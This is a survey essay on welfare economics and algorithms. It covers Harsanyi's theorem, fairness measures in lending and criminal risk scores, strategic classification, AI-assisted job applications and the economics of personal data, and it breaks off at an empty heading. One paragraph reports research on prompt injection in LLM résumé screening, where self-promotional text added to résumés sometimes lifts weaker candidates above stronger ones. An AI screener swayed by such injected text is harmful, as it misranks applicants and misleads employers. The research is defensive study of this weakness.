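In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum that starts from choices under risk. Suppose that each person's preferences and the planner's both obey expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Suppose also that the planner follows the Pareto principle for gambles, so that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is too. Then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

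W = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we set each person's utility to 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The planner assigns a value of 1 to giving them each a banana and 0 to giving them each a coconut. We want to find x, the planner's value for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

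One possible outcome gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto principle the outcome is worth a·w to the planner, where w is the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Similarly, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth s·v, where v is the value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann.

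The planner now compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both people the fruit they like (an apple for Ann, a strawberry for Bob) and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same chance of each fruit in both tosses, so the planner must be indifferent between them. The first toss is worth x/2 and the second (a·w + s·v)/2, so x = a·w + s·v, a weighted sum.

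*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later work repaired. The result is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner nearly follows the Pareto principle, the planner's objective is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The theorem rules out a planner who maximises the expected minimum. If Ann and Bob both get bananas on heads and both get coconuts on tails, the expected minimum is 1/2. If exactly one of them gets a banana whichever way the coin lands, the expected minimum is 0. The planner therefore prefers the first toss, even though neither Ann nor Bob does. Some philosophers and economists agree with this planner and reject the Pareto principle for gambles because it ignores inequality in the final outcome.

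The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They depend on w and v, the planner's judgements about favouring Ann or Bob. Equal weights also require the principle that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure well-being. They describe attitudes to gambles, and could equal, say, the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each would then have a total utility of about 4.5, against 3.2 if one had 10 and the other nothing, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes. If that ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think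 the theorem still matters, because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. A planner who thinks people should be cautious about gambling with their own well-being must also give priority to the worse off.

Harsanyi and Rawls also differ over risk. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski observes that they reached different rules from the same kind of thought experiment, in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises the average. In the table above, that chooser picks Feed 1, which has an average of 6.3, and accepts a one-in-three chance of being Chloe. Rawls's chooser protects the worst position and picks Feed 3.

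According to Tan and colleagues, researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that AI systems should maximise a weighted total of human preferences. Tan and colleagues deny that rational people must obey expected utility theory, since someone may reasonably be unable to compare two options. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, which is a strong assumption when people disagree about AI.

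### Welfare as a training objective

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, want developers to train models on their weighted welfare formula instead of plain accuracy, with weights that a social planner sets openly. They imagine a school that has funds to help some of its students pass an exit exam and trains a model on past data to predict who would benefit. From an accurate model, the school can learn who is likely to pass with help, but not how much passing would matter to each student or whether to favour those furthest behind.

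Rosenfeld and Xu would add these considerations in stages. Developers would first weight predictions by their value to each person, then include limits on places or money, and finally include people's own choices, such as whether to accept a place. Their position paper argues for a research programme without testing it.

They consider the reply that developers could leave prediction unchanged and apply welfare economics afterwards. They doubt this would be enough, and cite research on fairness, which grew out of a need to build social considerations into training. The reply seems right for a model that forecasts well for every student, because the school could then apply any weights it liked to the forecasts, but it is weaker when the model can't be accurate for everyone.

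A planner also needs to know which combinations of welfare an algorithm can achieve. In *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms*, Doval and Smolin (2025) identify these combinations for algorithms that affect people by informing someone else's decision. In their example, half the sellers in an online marketplace are good and half are bad. A seller earns 1 if buyers believe it is good with probability at least 2/3, 1/2 if they put the probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing if they put it lower. Every seller earns 1/2 if the marketplace reveals nothing about who is good, but if it reveals everything, good sellers earn 1 and bad sellers earn nothing.

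Doval and Smolin show that revealing nothing is the only way to give both types equal profits, and that it is inefficient. In their example, if the marketplace instead recommends all the good sellers and a random half of the bad ones, two-thirds of the recommended sellers are good, so each recommended seller earns 1. This raises good sellers' profits from 1/2 to 1, and bad sellers still earn 1/2 on average.

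Another algorithm labels two-thirds of the good sellers and one-third of the bad ones "recommended", and the rest "other". Good sellers then average 5/6 and bad ones 2/3. With equal weights on the two types, the sum is 1.5 under both algorithms, but the minimum and the product are higher under the second. All of these figures leave out the buyers, some of whom end up with a bad seller on the marketplace's recommendation, and counting them could change the choice again.

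Doval and Smolin's second example is about hiring. Two equally large groups of workers, A and B, each have half high-ability and half low-ability members, and employers pay each worker a wage equal to their expected ability, where low ability is 0 and high ability is 1. If the algorithm knows only ability, both groups earn 1/2 on average, whatever it reveals. If it also knows the group, it can give low-ability workers from A and high-ability workers from B the same label and identify everyone else correctly. Group A then averages 3/4 and group B 1/4. The overall average remains 1/2, so information only moves welfare between the groups, and a sum with equal weights ranks these outcomes equally. The example leaves out gains from matching workers to suitable jobs, which could let both groups benefit from better information.

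Language models have far too many parameters for a planner to compare every possible version. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes describing each version by its effects on people's welfare instead. Maximising the utilitarian sum then means maximising a linear function over a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the achievable combinations of effects. The same description makes it easier to use other social objectives. Developers who have only people's choices between pairs of answers would still need to estimate the effects, and errors in those estimates can reduce welfare.

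## Decisions about applicants: fairness, welfare and strategic behaviour

Banks, employers and universities use predictions to choose among applicants. Much of the debate over these systems is about whether they are fair to groups such as women or racial minorities, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure fairness. Most of these measures compare how a system treats people from different groups who are equally qualified by the decision-maker's own standard.

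Take a bank with applicants from two groups, A and B. Let W be 1 if an applicant gets a loan and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Predictive parity requires that the same share of borrowers repay in each group:

E[M | W = 1, group A] = E[M | W = 1, group B].

Equal true-positive rates require that the same share of people who would repay get loans in each group:

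E[W | M = 1, group A] = E[W | M = 1, group B].

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in group B. A bank with a good but imperfect model lends to 72 of the repayers and 8 of the defaulters in A, and to 18 of the repayers and 2 of the defaulters in B. In both groups, 90% of borrowers repay and 90% of repayers get loans, so the bank passes both tests. But a defaulter's chance of getting a loan is 40% in A (8 of 20) and 2.5% in B (2 of 80).

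This is an instance of a general result that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and Alexandra Chouldechova found independently. If the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, the bank can't equalise across groups both the repayment rates among accepted and rejected applicants and the acceptance rates among repayers and defaulters. The conflict disappears when prediction is perfect. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) gives a short proof.

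### Perfect prediction and a wider gap

Now suppose the bank predicts repayment perfectly and lends to exactly the 80 people in A and the 20 in B who would repay. Every borrower repays and everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the bank passes both tests. If a loan adds 1 to a borrower's welfare, and average welfare starts at 10 in A and 5 in B, the loans raise the averages to 10.8 and 5.2 and widen the gap from 5 to 5.6.

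Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make three criticisms of fairness measures that all apply here. The measures allow inequality justified by "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. They cover only a single decision, so they leave out the gap of 5 that existed before anyone applied. They also leave out inequality within groups, such as the new difference between the 20 borrowers in B and the group's other 80 members.

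Kasy imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over a Black employee, Jamal, because it predicts that he will have to care for elderly relatives and be less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system doesn't discriminate, since it maximises profits as intended. People may well disagree about whether carers should lose promotions, but anyone who measures merit by profit has already accepted the company's answer.

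Compared with no lending at all, however, the loans in the lending example make 100 people better off and nobody worse off. This is a Pareto improvement, so a wider gap doesn't by itself make the loans bad. The criticism is stronger when better prediction takes something away from people. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, a decision-maker who can't tell applicants apart finds it worthwhile to accept everyone. This fails predictive parity, because one group succeeds more often than the other. With perfect prediction, the decision-maker can reject everyone who would not succeed. The system then satisfies predictive parity, but the people it rejects have lost something they valued.

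Another of their examples concerns affirmative action. Half of each group is productive, but one group starts 1 unit of welfare behind, and a job adds 1 unit. A subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group and only the productive half of the other. The gap in average welfare falls to 0.5, but the employer fails predictive parity because half of its hires from the disadvantaged group are unproductive, while all of its hires from the other group are productive. If the subsidy ends, the employer satisfies predictive parity, but the gap returns to 1.

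A duty to satisfy predictive parity can even hurt some people without helping anyone. To adapt Kasy and Abebe's numbers, suppose group A has ten workers at each productivity level from 0 to 3, while group B has twenty at 1 and twenty at 2. The wage is 0.7, so the employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1. It uses the same standard for both groups, but its hires average 2 in A and 1.5 in B, which violates predictive parity. The cheapest way to comply is to reject the twenty people in B with a productivity of 1. They lose their jobs, the employer loses 6 in profit, and nobody gains. The problem is probably more general. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

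Kasy and Abebe also analysed real data from Compas, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' scores by the same amount, and the other predicts perfectly who will reoffend within two years. In the table, the spread is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time among all defendants.

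| Scores | Reoffended, among those scored above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves with each row. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles, from about 12 days with the adjusted scores to about 23.5 with the actual scores, but perfect prediction hardly changes it. Perfect prediction mostly increases inequality among defendants in general. The jail times are estimates that rest on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in scores are unrelated to other causes of jail time.

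### The case for fairness measures

Fairness measures do have the practical advantage that people can audit them. To check predictive parity, an auditor needs a list of loans, the borrowers' groups and their repayment records. The auditor doesn't have to decide what a loan is worth to anyone or choose welfare weights. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, note that welfare economists rarely explain how to choose such weights. True-positive rates are harder to audit, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

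Some audits don't need data on outcomes. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used synthetic résumés with varied details to test language models that summarise résumés or rank applicants. The rankings were highly sensitive to changes in gender and race, but they could be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics, which suggests that part of the problem is general unreliability. An auditor who varied only names might have attributed all of the sensitivity to bias.

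Kasy and Abebe propose a different kind of audit, which estimates how an algorithm changes the distribution of welfare. The auditor first has to make the same choices as anyone who uses a social welfare function, such as whether to measure welfare by income or by days in jail. Kasy and Abebe suggest reporting the effect at every percentile by default. The auditor also has to estimate what would have happened to people under a different algorithm, which is much harder than counting repaid loans.

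The criticism about merit also doesn't apply to demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates whatever people's merit. In the United States, an acceptance rate for one group below 80% of another's is often treated as a warning sign of discrimination. At the bank with perfect predictions, B's acceptance rate is only 25% of A's. But equal rates wouldn't close the gap in welfare either. If the bank gave 50 loans to each group and each loan still added 1, both averages would rise by 0.5 and the gap would stay at 5.

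These measures seem most useful for finding problems, and making them targets seems risky. A large difference in error rates is a good reason to investigate a bank, even if forcing the rates to be equal would be a bad remedy. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) is more sceptical and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

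### When applicants know the rule

Applicants who know a decision rule can change the information it uses, which the discussion so far has ignored. For example, children who grow up with many books at home tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with this example and models the problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first.

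The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects an applicant with characteristics x. Each applicant then decides whether to change x to some x′, at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1, the applicant chooses x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly by their original characteristics, so it has to predict how they will respond to f before choosing it. Computer scientists call this strategic classification.

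Suppose people with credit scores above 60 repay their loans and the rest default. A loan is worth 1,000 euros to an applicant, and applicants can raise their scores for 100 euros a point, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the bank sets the threshold at 60, people with scores between 50 and 60 will pay to reach it, and the bank will make many bad loans. If it sets the threshold at 70, people with scores between 60 and 70 will pay to reach it, but for anyone below 60 this would cost more than the loan is worth. The bank then makes the right decision about every applicant, even though many of the scores are inflated.

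This works because the bank knows the costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples, using an efficient algorithm, when costs have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

The cost of buying books fits this form, since it depends only on how many the family has and how many it wants. For general cost functions, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at how hard it is for spammers to change their messages. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when the guess was off and there was only a little gaming.

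The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues think this is fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy may also be unnecessary. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that disclosure leads to gaming only if applicants can change the disclosed characteristics enough to alter the decision, and find it worthwhile to do so. A bank could explain how it treats past defaults, for instance, because applicants cannot erase them.

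### Who pays for the bank's accuracy

In the credit example, good borrowers pay for the bank's accuracy. With the threshold at 70, someone with a score of 62 pays 800 euros to get a loan worth 1,000, although they would have repaid anyway. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the social burden:

E[lowest cost of getting accepted | the applicant deserves acceptance].

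If good borrowers' scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80, the burden is zero at a threshold of 60 and 250 euros at a threshold of 70. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, the burden on deserving applicants rises whenever a decision-maker becomes more accurate than it would be using the rule that is best without gaming. They recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes, since a bank that considers only its own accuracy will choose the one with the highest burden.

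The burden is also unequal if some people find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose raising a score by one point costs 100 euros in group A but 200 in group B, perhaps because people in B have less spare money to move between accounts. With the threshold at 70, people in B with scores between 60 and 65 would have to pay more than the loan is worth, so they go without it, although they would have repaid. If the bank lowers the threshold to 65, people in A with scores between 55 and 60 can pay to reach it. Any threshold between 65 and 70 leads to some of both mistakes.

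Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, find this pattern in a more general model, where the decision-maker wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the disadvantaged group. Their example is the SAT, the American university admissions test. Courses in test-taking tricks raise the scores of students who can afford them without making those students better prepared for university.

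Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group, an obvious remedy, can backfire. Suppose the bank had set the threshold at 65 to avoid missing good borrowers in B. A subsidy now cuts B's cost to 100 euros a point, so the bank can raise the threshold to 70 and still include them. Someone in B with a score of 62 used to pay 600 euros for three points and now pays 800 for eight. No good borrower in B is better off than before, many are worse off, and people in A lose too. Only the bank gains, provided the extra accuracy is worth more to it than it spends on the subsidy.

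The size of these effects in practice is less clear. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold would therefore place a larger burden on creditworthy Black applicants than on their white counterparts. However, the study assumes the cost of raising a score, and its data don't show how many people game their scores or what they spend on it.

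### Gaming and real improvement

The credit example assumed that nothing applicants do to raise their scores makes them more likely to repay. But some of what people do to get accepted is what the decision-maker wants. An applicant might pay off an old debt and become a safer borrower, or open accounts just to look like one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat this as a choice about where to put effort, and work out exactly when a decision-maker can design a rule that leads people to choose the kind of effort it wants.

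Applicants can also correct a mistake by changing their data, which *Algorithmic Opacity* gives as a further reason to disclose rules. For example, a reliable person who has always paid in cash may get a low score because they have no credit history. If they take out a credit card only to build a history, they are responding strategically, but the bank ends up with a more accurate picture of them.

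In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), whether applicants manipulate or improve depends on how far they start from the threshold. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but is more effective. Applicants close to the threshold manipulate, even though improvement would be certain to succeed, because manipulation takes little effort and is unlikely to fail. Those further away improve when doing so takes fairly little effort, but when it takes a great deal, everyone who does anything manipulates.

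This suggests that a subsidy should support only improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse, meaning real changes that would lead to acceptance, but not the cost of manipulation. A large enough subsidy narrows the differences between groups. However, improvement is hard to distinguish from manipulation. A bank can pay for a course in managing debt, but the course may also teach people which accounts to open before they apply.

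Decision-makers who can't predict which applicants will really improve may do better to assume that everyone will game the rule than to assume that nobody will respond to it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies linear rules in a setting where people's changes can alter their real outcomes. It shows that, under its assumptions, the best rule for a world of pure gaming is a better approximation to the optimum than the best rule for a world where nobody responds. The experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

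### Applications written with AI

Generative AI has made polished applications much easier to produce. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites recent evidence that cover letters have become less informative and that employers value customised applications less. But it also cites a study in which simpler writing assistance increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

In their model, an employer can see an applicant's credentials and work history but has to judge other qualities from a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Applicants can exaggerate, and they differ in how cheaply they can do it. An applicant of true quality x and manipulation ability θ who submits a report of r > x pays a cost of

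c((r − x)/θ).

An excellent report may therefore come from an excellent candidate, or from a mediocre one who is very good with AI. As differences in θ grow, the two candidates become harder to tell apart under any rule. Qian and Yu prove that the socially best way to hire, counting both the value of good matches and applicants' costs, approaches selection on credentials and work history alone. This result takes into account every rule, including those that offer applicants different chances of a job for different reports.

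That could be bad news for good candidates without credentials, but reports can still be of some use. Qian and Yu propose hiring applicants with strong credentials directly and letting some of the others choose to qualify by submitting a report that meets a very high standard. If the standard is high enough, even the most skilled manipulators will find it worth meeting only if their true quality is also high. Few people get in this way, but they can be better than the applicants they displace. As the differences in θ grow, this combination captures nearly all the welfare that reports can still add.

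An employer may not choose this system, because applicants bear the cost of the reports. Qian and Yu show that an employer can end up hiring the same people it would have chosen from credentials alone, while applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on their applications. Dropping the requirement would then help applicants without hurting the employer. The model's main weakness is its assumption that, among people with the same credentials, skill at manipulation is unrelated to true quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most.

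Applicants can also target the AI that reads their applications. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding subtle self-promotional text, but no new qualifications, to résumés ranked by language models. The added text worked best when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, and it stopped working when the practice became widespread. It could occasionally move a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

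### Bringing the two fields together

Finocchiaro and colleagues argue that machine learning and mechanism design each miss part of the problem. Machine learning traditionally treats people as data points without agency, so its fairness measures tend to ignore their preferences and strategic behaviour. Mechanism design accounts for both, but it often assumes that the designer knows people's preferences, or at least their distribution. It also tends to overlook systematic discrimination against groups and the question of who suffers when a prediction is wrong.

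Finocchiaro and colleagues discuss lending as one example. A bank that treats lending as a prediction problem estimates whether each applicant will repay, but repayment depends partly on the interest rate, which the bank sets. They cite Pew Research Center figures showing that lenders refused mortgages to 27.4% of Black applicants, compared with about 11% of white applicants. The figures also show that 39% of Black borrowers paid more than 5% interest, compared with 28% of white borrowers.

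Suppose a borrower takes out 10,000 euros for a year and can afford to pay back 10,600. They would repay at 5% interest, when they owe 10,500, but default at 8%, when they owe 10,800. A model trained on loans at 8% will correctly predict the default, so refusing the loan won't count as a mistake under either predictive parity or equal true-positive rates. A mechanism designer would ask what rate the bank should offer, but would often take the prediction as given, including any errors it inherited from past discrimination. In the lending example, only 20 of the 100 people in group B would repay, but more might have done so at a lower interest rate.

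## Personal data that reveals other people

A bank uses the records of earlier borrowers to predict whether an applicant will repay. Those records affect the applicant, who had no say over them. Most privacy rules instead guard against someone finding out a fact about a particular person in the data.

### Hiding one person in a database

Deleting names gives weak protection. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) recounts how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" files with public voter rolls. Publishing only totals can also expose individuals. If a hospital reveals how many of its patients carry the sickle cell trait, and how many patients not named Mr. X carry it, subtracting the second number from the first shows whether Mr. X carries it.

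Differential privacy is a stricter standard. Let M be an algorithm that takes in a database and produces a report, such as a table or a trained model, with some randomness along the way. Take two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one person's data is in only one of them. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible reports,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

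A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, joining the database can multiply the probability of any report by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. The same limit applies to anything that others later do because of the report, whatever else they know. If a study that leaves you out would give you a 1% chance of losing your job, taking part would raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. When an organisation publishes several reports from the same data, their εs add up. Social scientists have argued over how the US census should allocate its "privacy budget", the total ε it allows.

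An old survey technique for embarrassing questions shows how the randomness protects respondents. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone with the embarrassing trait says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4, so a yes is only weak evidence of the trait. Either answer is no more than three times as likely from one of these people as from the other, which corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. The survey can still estimate how common the trait is. If 40% of people say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.40 − 0.50 = 30%.

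Kasy concludes that differential privacy impairs machine learning very little. That seems right for patterns that many people share, but Dwork and Roth point out that answers become less accurate with a smaller ε or more questions. In the coin survey, the standard error of that 30% estimate is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 people and about 10 points with 100. The loss of accuracy therefore mainly affects research into small groups, such as patients with a rare disease.

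### The insurance case

The better an algorithm preserves patterns, the less it protects people from what others do with those patterns. Kasy's example is a health insurer that can see its customers' risk factors but not their illnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the customers have a risk factor and cost 3,000 euros a year each, while the others cost 500. The insurer doesn't know that the factor matters, so it charges everyone the average cost of 1,000 euros. It then offers patients 20 euros each for their illness records and promises differential privacy.

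A high-risk patient who refuses to sell their records gives up 20 euros and gains nothing, because other patients' records are enough to reveal the pattern. So everyone sells. The insurer keeps its promise to every patient, but if premiums then follow costs, high-risk patients end up 1,980 euros worse off and the rest 520 euros better off.

The formula allows this because its protection weakens as groups get larger. For a group of k people, the bound is e^(kε). At ε = 0.01, one patient can change the probability of a report by about 1%. For 1,000 patients the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is no protection. Any useful study has to work this way, since replacing 1,000 patients ought to change the result.

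### Why the price of data falls

An externality is an effect of someone's action that falls on other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) examines how data externalities affect the price of data. In its model, a platform wants to predict a trait of each user, such as how much they would pay for a holiday. It can buy a signal from each user, which is the trait plus random noise. The model measures what the platform learns about a user by how much the average squared error of its best guess falls.

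Suppose Ana's and Boris's traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise in each signal also has a variance of 1. Without any data, the platform's squared error about Ana averages 1. If only Ana shares, it falls by 1²/2 = 0.5. If only Boris shares, it falls by 0.9²/2 = 0.405, although Ana has revealed nothing. That leaves 0.595 for the platform to learn. If Ana now shares as well, her signal adds

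0.595² / (0.595 + 1) ≈ 0.22,

so the platform learns about 0.63 in total.

Ana will sell her data for a price that covers the privacy she loses by selling it. Suppose she and Boris each value a unit of privacy at 2, while a unit of information is worth 1 to the platform. If only Ana sells, she loses 0.5 units of privacy and wants 2 × 0.5 = 1. If both sell, each accepts about 0.44. The platform can therefore buy both people's data for about 0.89, less than it would pay for one person's data alone.

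The buyer learns 1.25 units about the two of them and makes a profit of 0.37. Ana and Boris each lose privacy worth 1.25 and receive 0.44, so each is 0.81 worse off. If Ana refused while Boris sold, she would still lose 2 × 0.405 = 0.81 from what his data reveals about her. Two people who value privacy highly therefore sell their data for about a third of what they lose, so people's willingness to give their data away is weaker evidence that they hardly value privacy than some economists take it to be.

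The effect is much stronger in a large group. If very many people are as similar to one another as Ana and Boris are, the others' signals reveal 0.9 of the variance in Ana's trait. Her own signal adds only 0.009, so her price drops below 0.02. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) also finds that when consumers have the same underlying preferences, one more person's signal adds almost nothing once the group is large.

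People who never sell their data can lose as well. If Ana values a unit of privacy at 0.5 and Boris values it at 10, she sells for 0.25 and he loses about 4, because her data also reveals information about him. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values their information all have data unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise it can easily be inefficient, and in some cases people and the platform would be better off in total without a data market.

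### Why ownership is not enough

Ana and Boris already have the property rights over their data that some reformers, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, want to give people. They end up worse off even though the platform pays for all the data it takes.

Competition between platforms doesn't reliably help either. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people may split between two platforms to escape what others reveal about them, and then lose the benefits of all using the same service. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* gives another reason for the low price of data. People can sell the same data to several firms, and firms that expect this offer little for it.

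A more promising right would cover other people's data. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies a shop that passes customer records to a second seller, such as an insurer. Suppose an insurance policy is worth 3 to some customers and 1 to others. If the insurer thinks a customer has a 30% chance of valuing the policy at 3, it charges 1, since charging 3 would earn only 0.9 on average. Someone else's record might raise that estimate to 40%. Charging 3 would then earn 1.2 on average, so the price triples for a customer who disclosed nothing. A record that lowers the estimate from 40% to 30% cuts the price from 3 to 1, which benefits the customer.

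In Sun's model, the best policy lets each customer veto the use of another person's record to set the price that customer is charged. People block the uses that hurt them and allow the rest, which works better than either a ban or unrestricted use. Health insurance would be harder, because if only high-risk patients use the veto, the insurer can treat a veto as a sign of risk. The law would have to forbid that too. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) also compares no rules, a ban and a market for data that sellers pass on. It emphasizes whether the customers who would pay most for the product are also those who most dislike having their data used.

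A market for personal data can fail even when each person's data reveals nothing about anyone else. *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) describes a platform that cares about its users and groups some who would pay 3 for a merchant's product with others who would pay 1, so that the merchant can't tell them apart. If enough people in the group would pay only 1, the merchant charges everyone in it 1. The presence of these people saves each of the others 2, but they gain nothing from the lower price. The payment for their data may not reflect the benefit to others, so too few of them sell it. In some cases the market unravels until nobody trades any data, which is the worst outcome for welfare.

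Policymakers are still arguing over whether people should be allowed to trade personal data. In 2025 the European Commission rejected an arrangement that made Facebook and Instagram users pay a high fee to avoid full data collection. In *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) propose a regulated market instead. A platform would have to offer a free and fairly private version by default and pay users who agree to share more. It could charge users who want no advertising. Nobody could trade sensitive data. They compare these rules to labour law, which lets people sell their time but forbids indentured servitude.

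The default would give users more leverage because the platform would have to make them an offer. It wouldn't stop the price from falling, because once most users have accepted, the platform has little reason to pay the next one much. The ban avoids this problem because it covers everybody at once, but ordinary data can also reveal sensitive facts. Dwork and Roth mention a man who has bought bread for years and suddenly buys almost none, which might lead an analyst to conclude that he has diabetes.

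Heidhues and colleagues study advertising, but individual bargaining over AI training data probably faces the same difficulty. A developer that already has the work of thousands of similar writers loses very little if one more refuses, so a writer who negotiates alone has almost no bargaining power.

### Taxes, mediators and unions

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is a tax. Acemoglu and colleagues show that personalised taxes would solve the problem in their model. People whose data sales do more good than harm would pay nothing, and everyone else would face a tax high enough to stop them selling. But the tax office would need to know how much each person values privacy and which other people their data reveals.

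A uniform tax needs less information but is much less precise. To stop Ana from exposing Boris when he values privacy at 10, the tax on each sale has to exceed about 0.66, the platform's profit from buying her signal. The same tax would also stop sales by two people who both value privacy at 0.5, even though their sales create a total gain of 0.63. *Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) distinguishes a tax meant to reduce data collection from one meant to raise money for redistribution. A tax high enough to end collection raises no money.

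Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer a trusted mediator that collects everyone's data and removes whatever it reveals about people who don't want to sell. If Ana sells and Boris doesn't, the mediator passes on her signal minus 0.9 times his, which is uncorrelated with Boris's trait. The scheme also raises prices, because anyone who refuses to sell now stays completely hidden. When both sell, each must therefore be paid for the full 0.63.

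Acemoglu and colleagues state that the platform still learns as much as before about the people who sell. This is true if both people sell, because the platform can then undo the subtraction. But if only Ana sells, the number the platform receives explains less than 2% of the variance in her trait, so she has almost no information left to sell. When two people are this similar, protecting one means hiding most of what the other could reveal. The mediator also has to hold the data of everyone who refused to sell, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if people can fully trust the mediator.

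A data union would bargain for its members. In the example where both value privacy at 2, Ana would not sell for 0.44 if she knew that Boris was refusing to sell, but the model assumes that the platform can steer them to the outcome it prefers. If they could agree to refuse, the platform would have to offer one of them at least 1 to break the agreement, and it would lose money whether it then bought one signal or both. Galperti and colleagues prove that a union which manages consumers' data, sells part of it and shares out the proceeds also makes the market in their model efficient. This works because the union takes every consumer's interests into account. A union of people like Ana in the example where she values privacy at 0.5 would sell, and expose people like Boris who never joined.

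### When sharing helps other people

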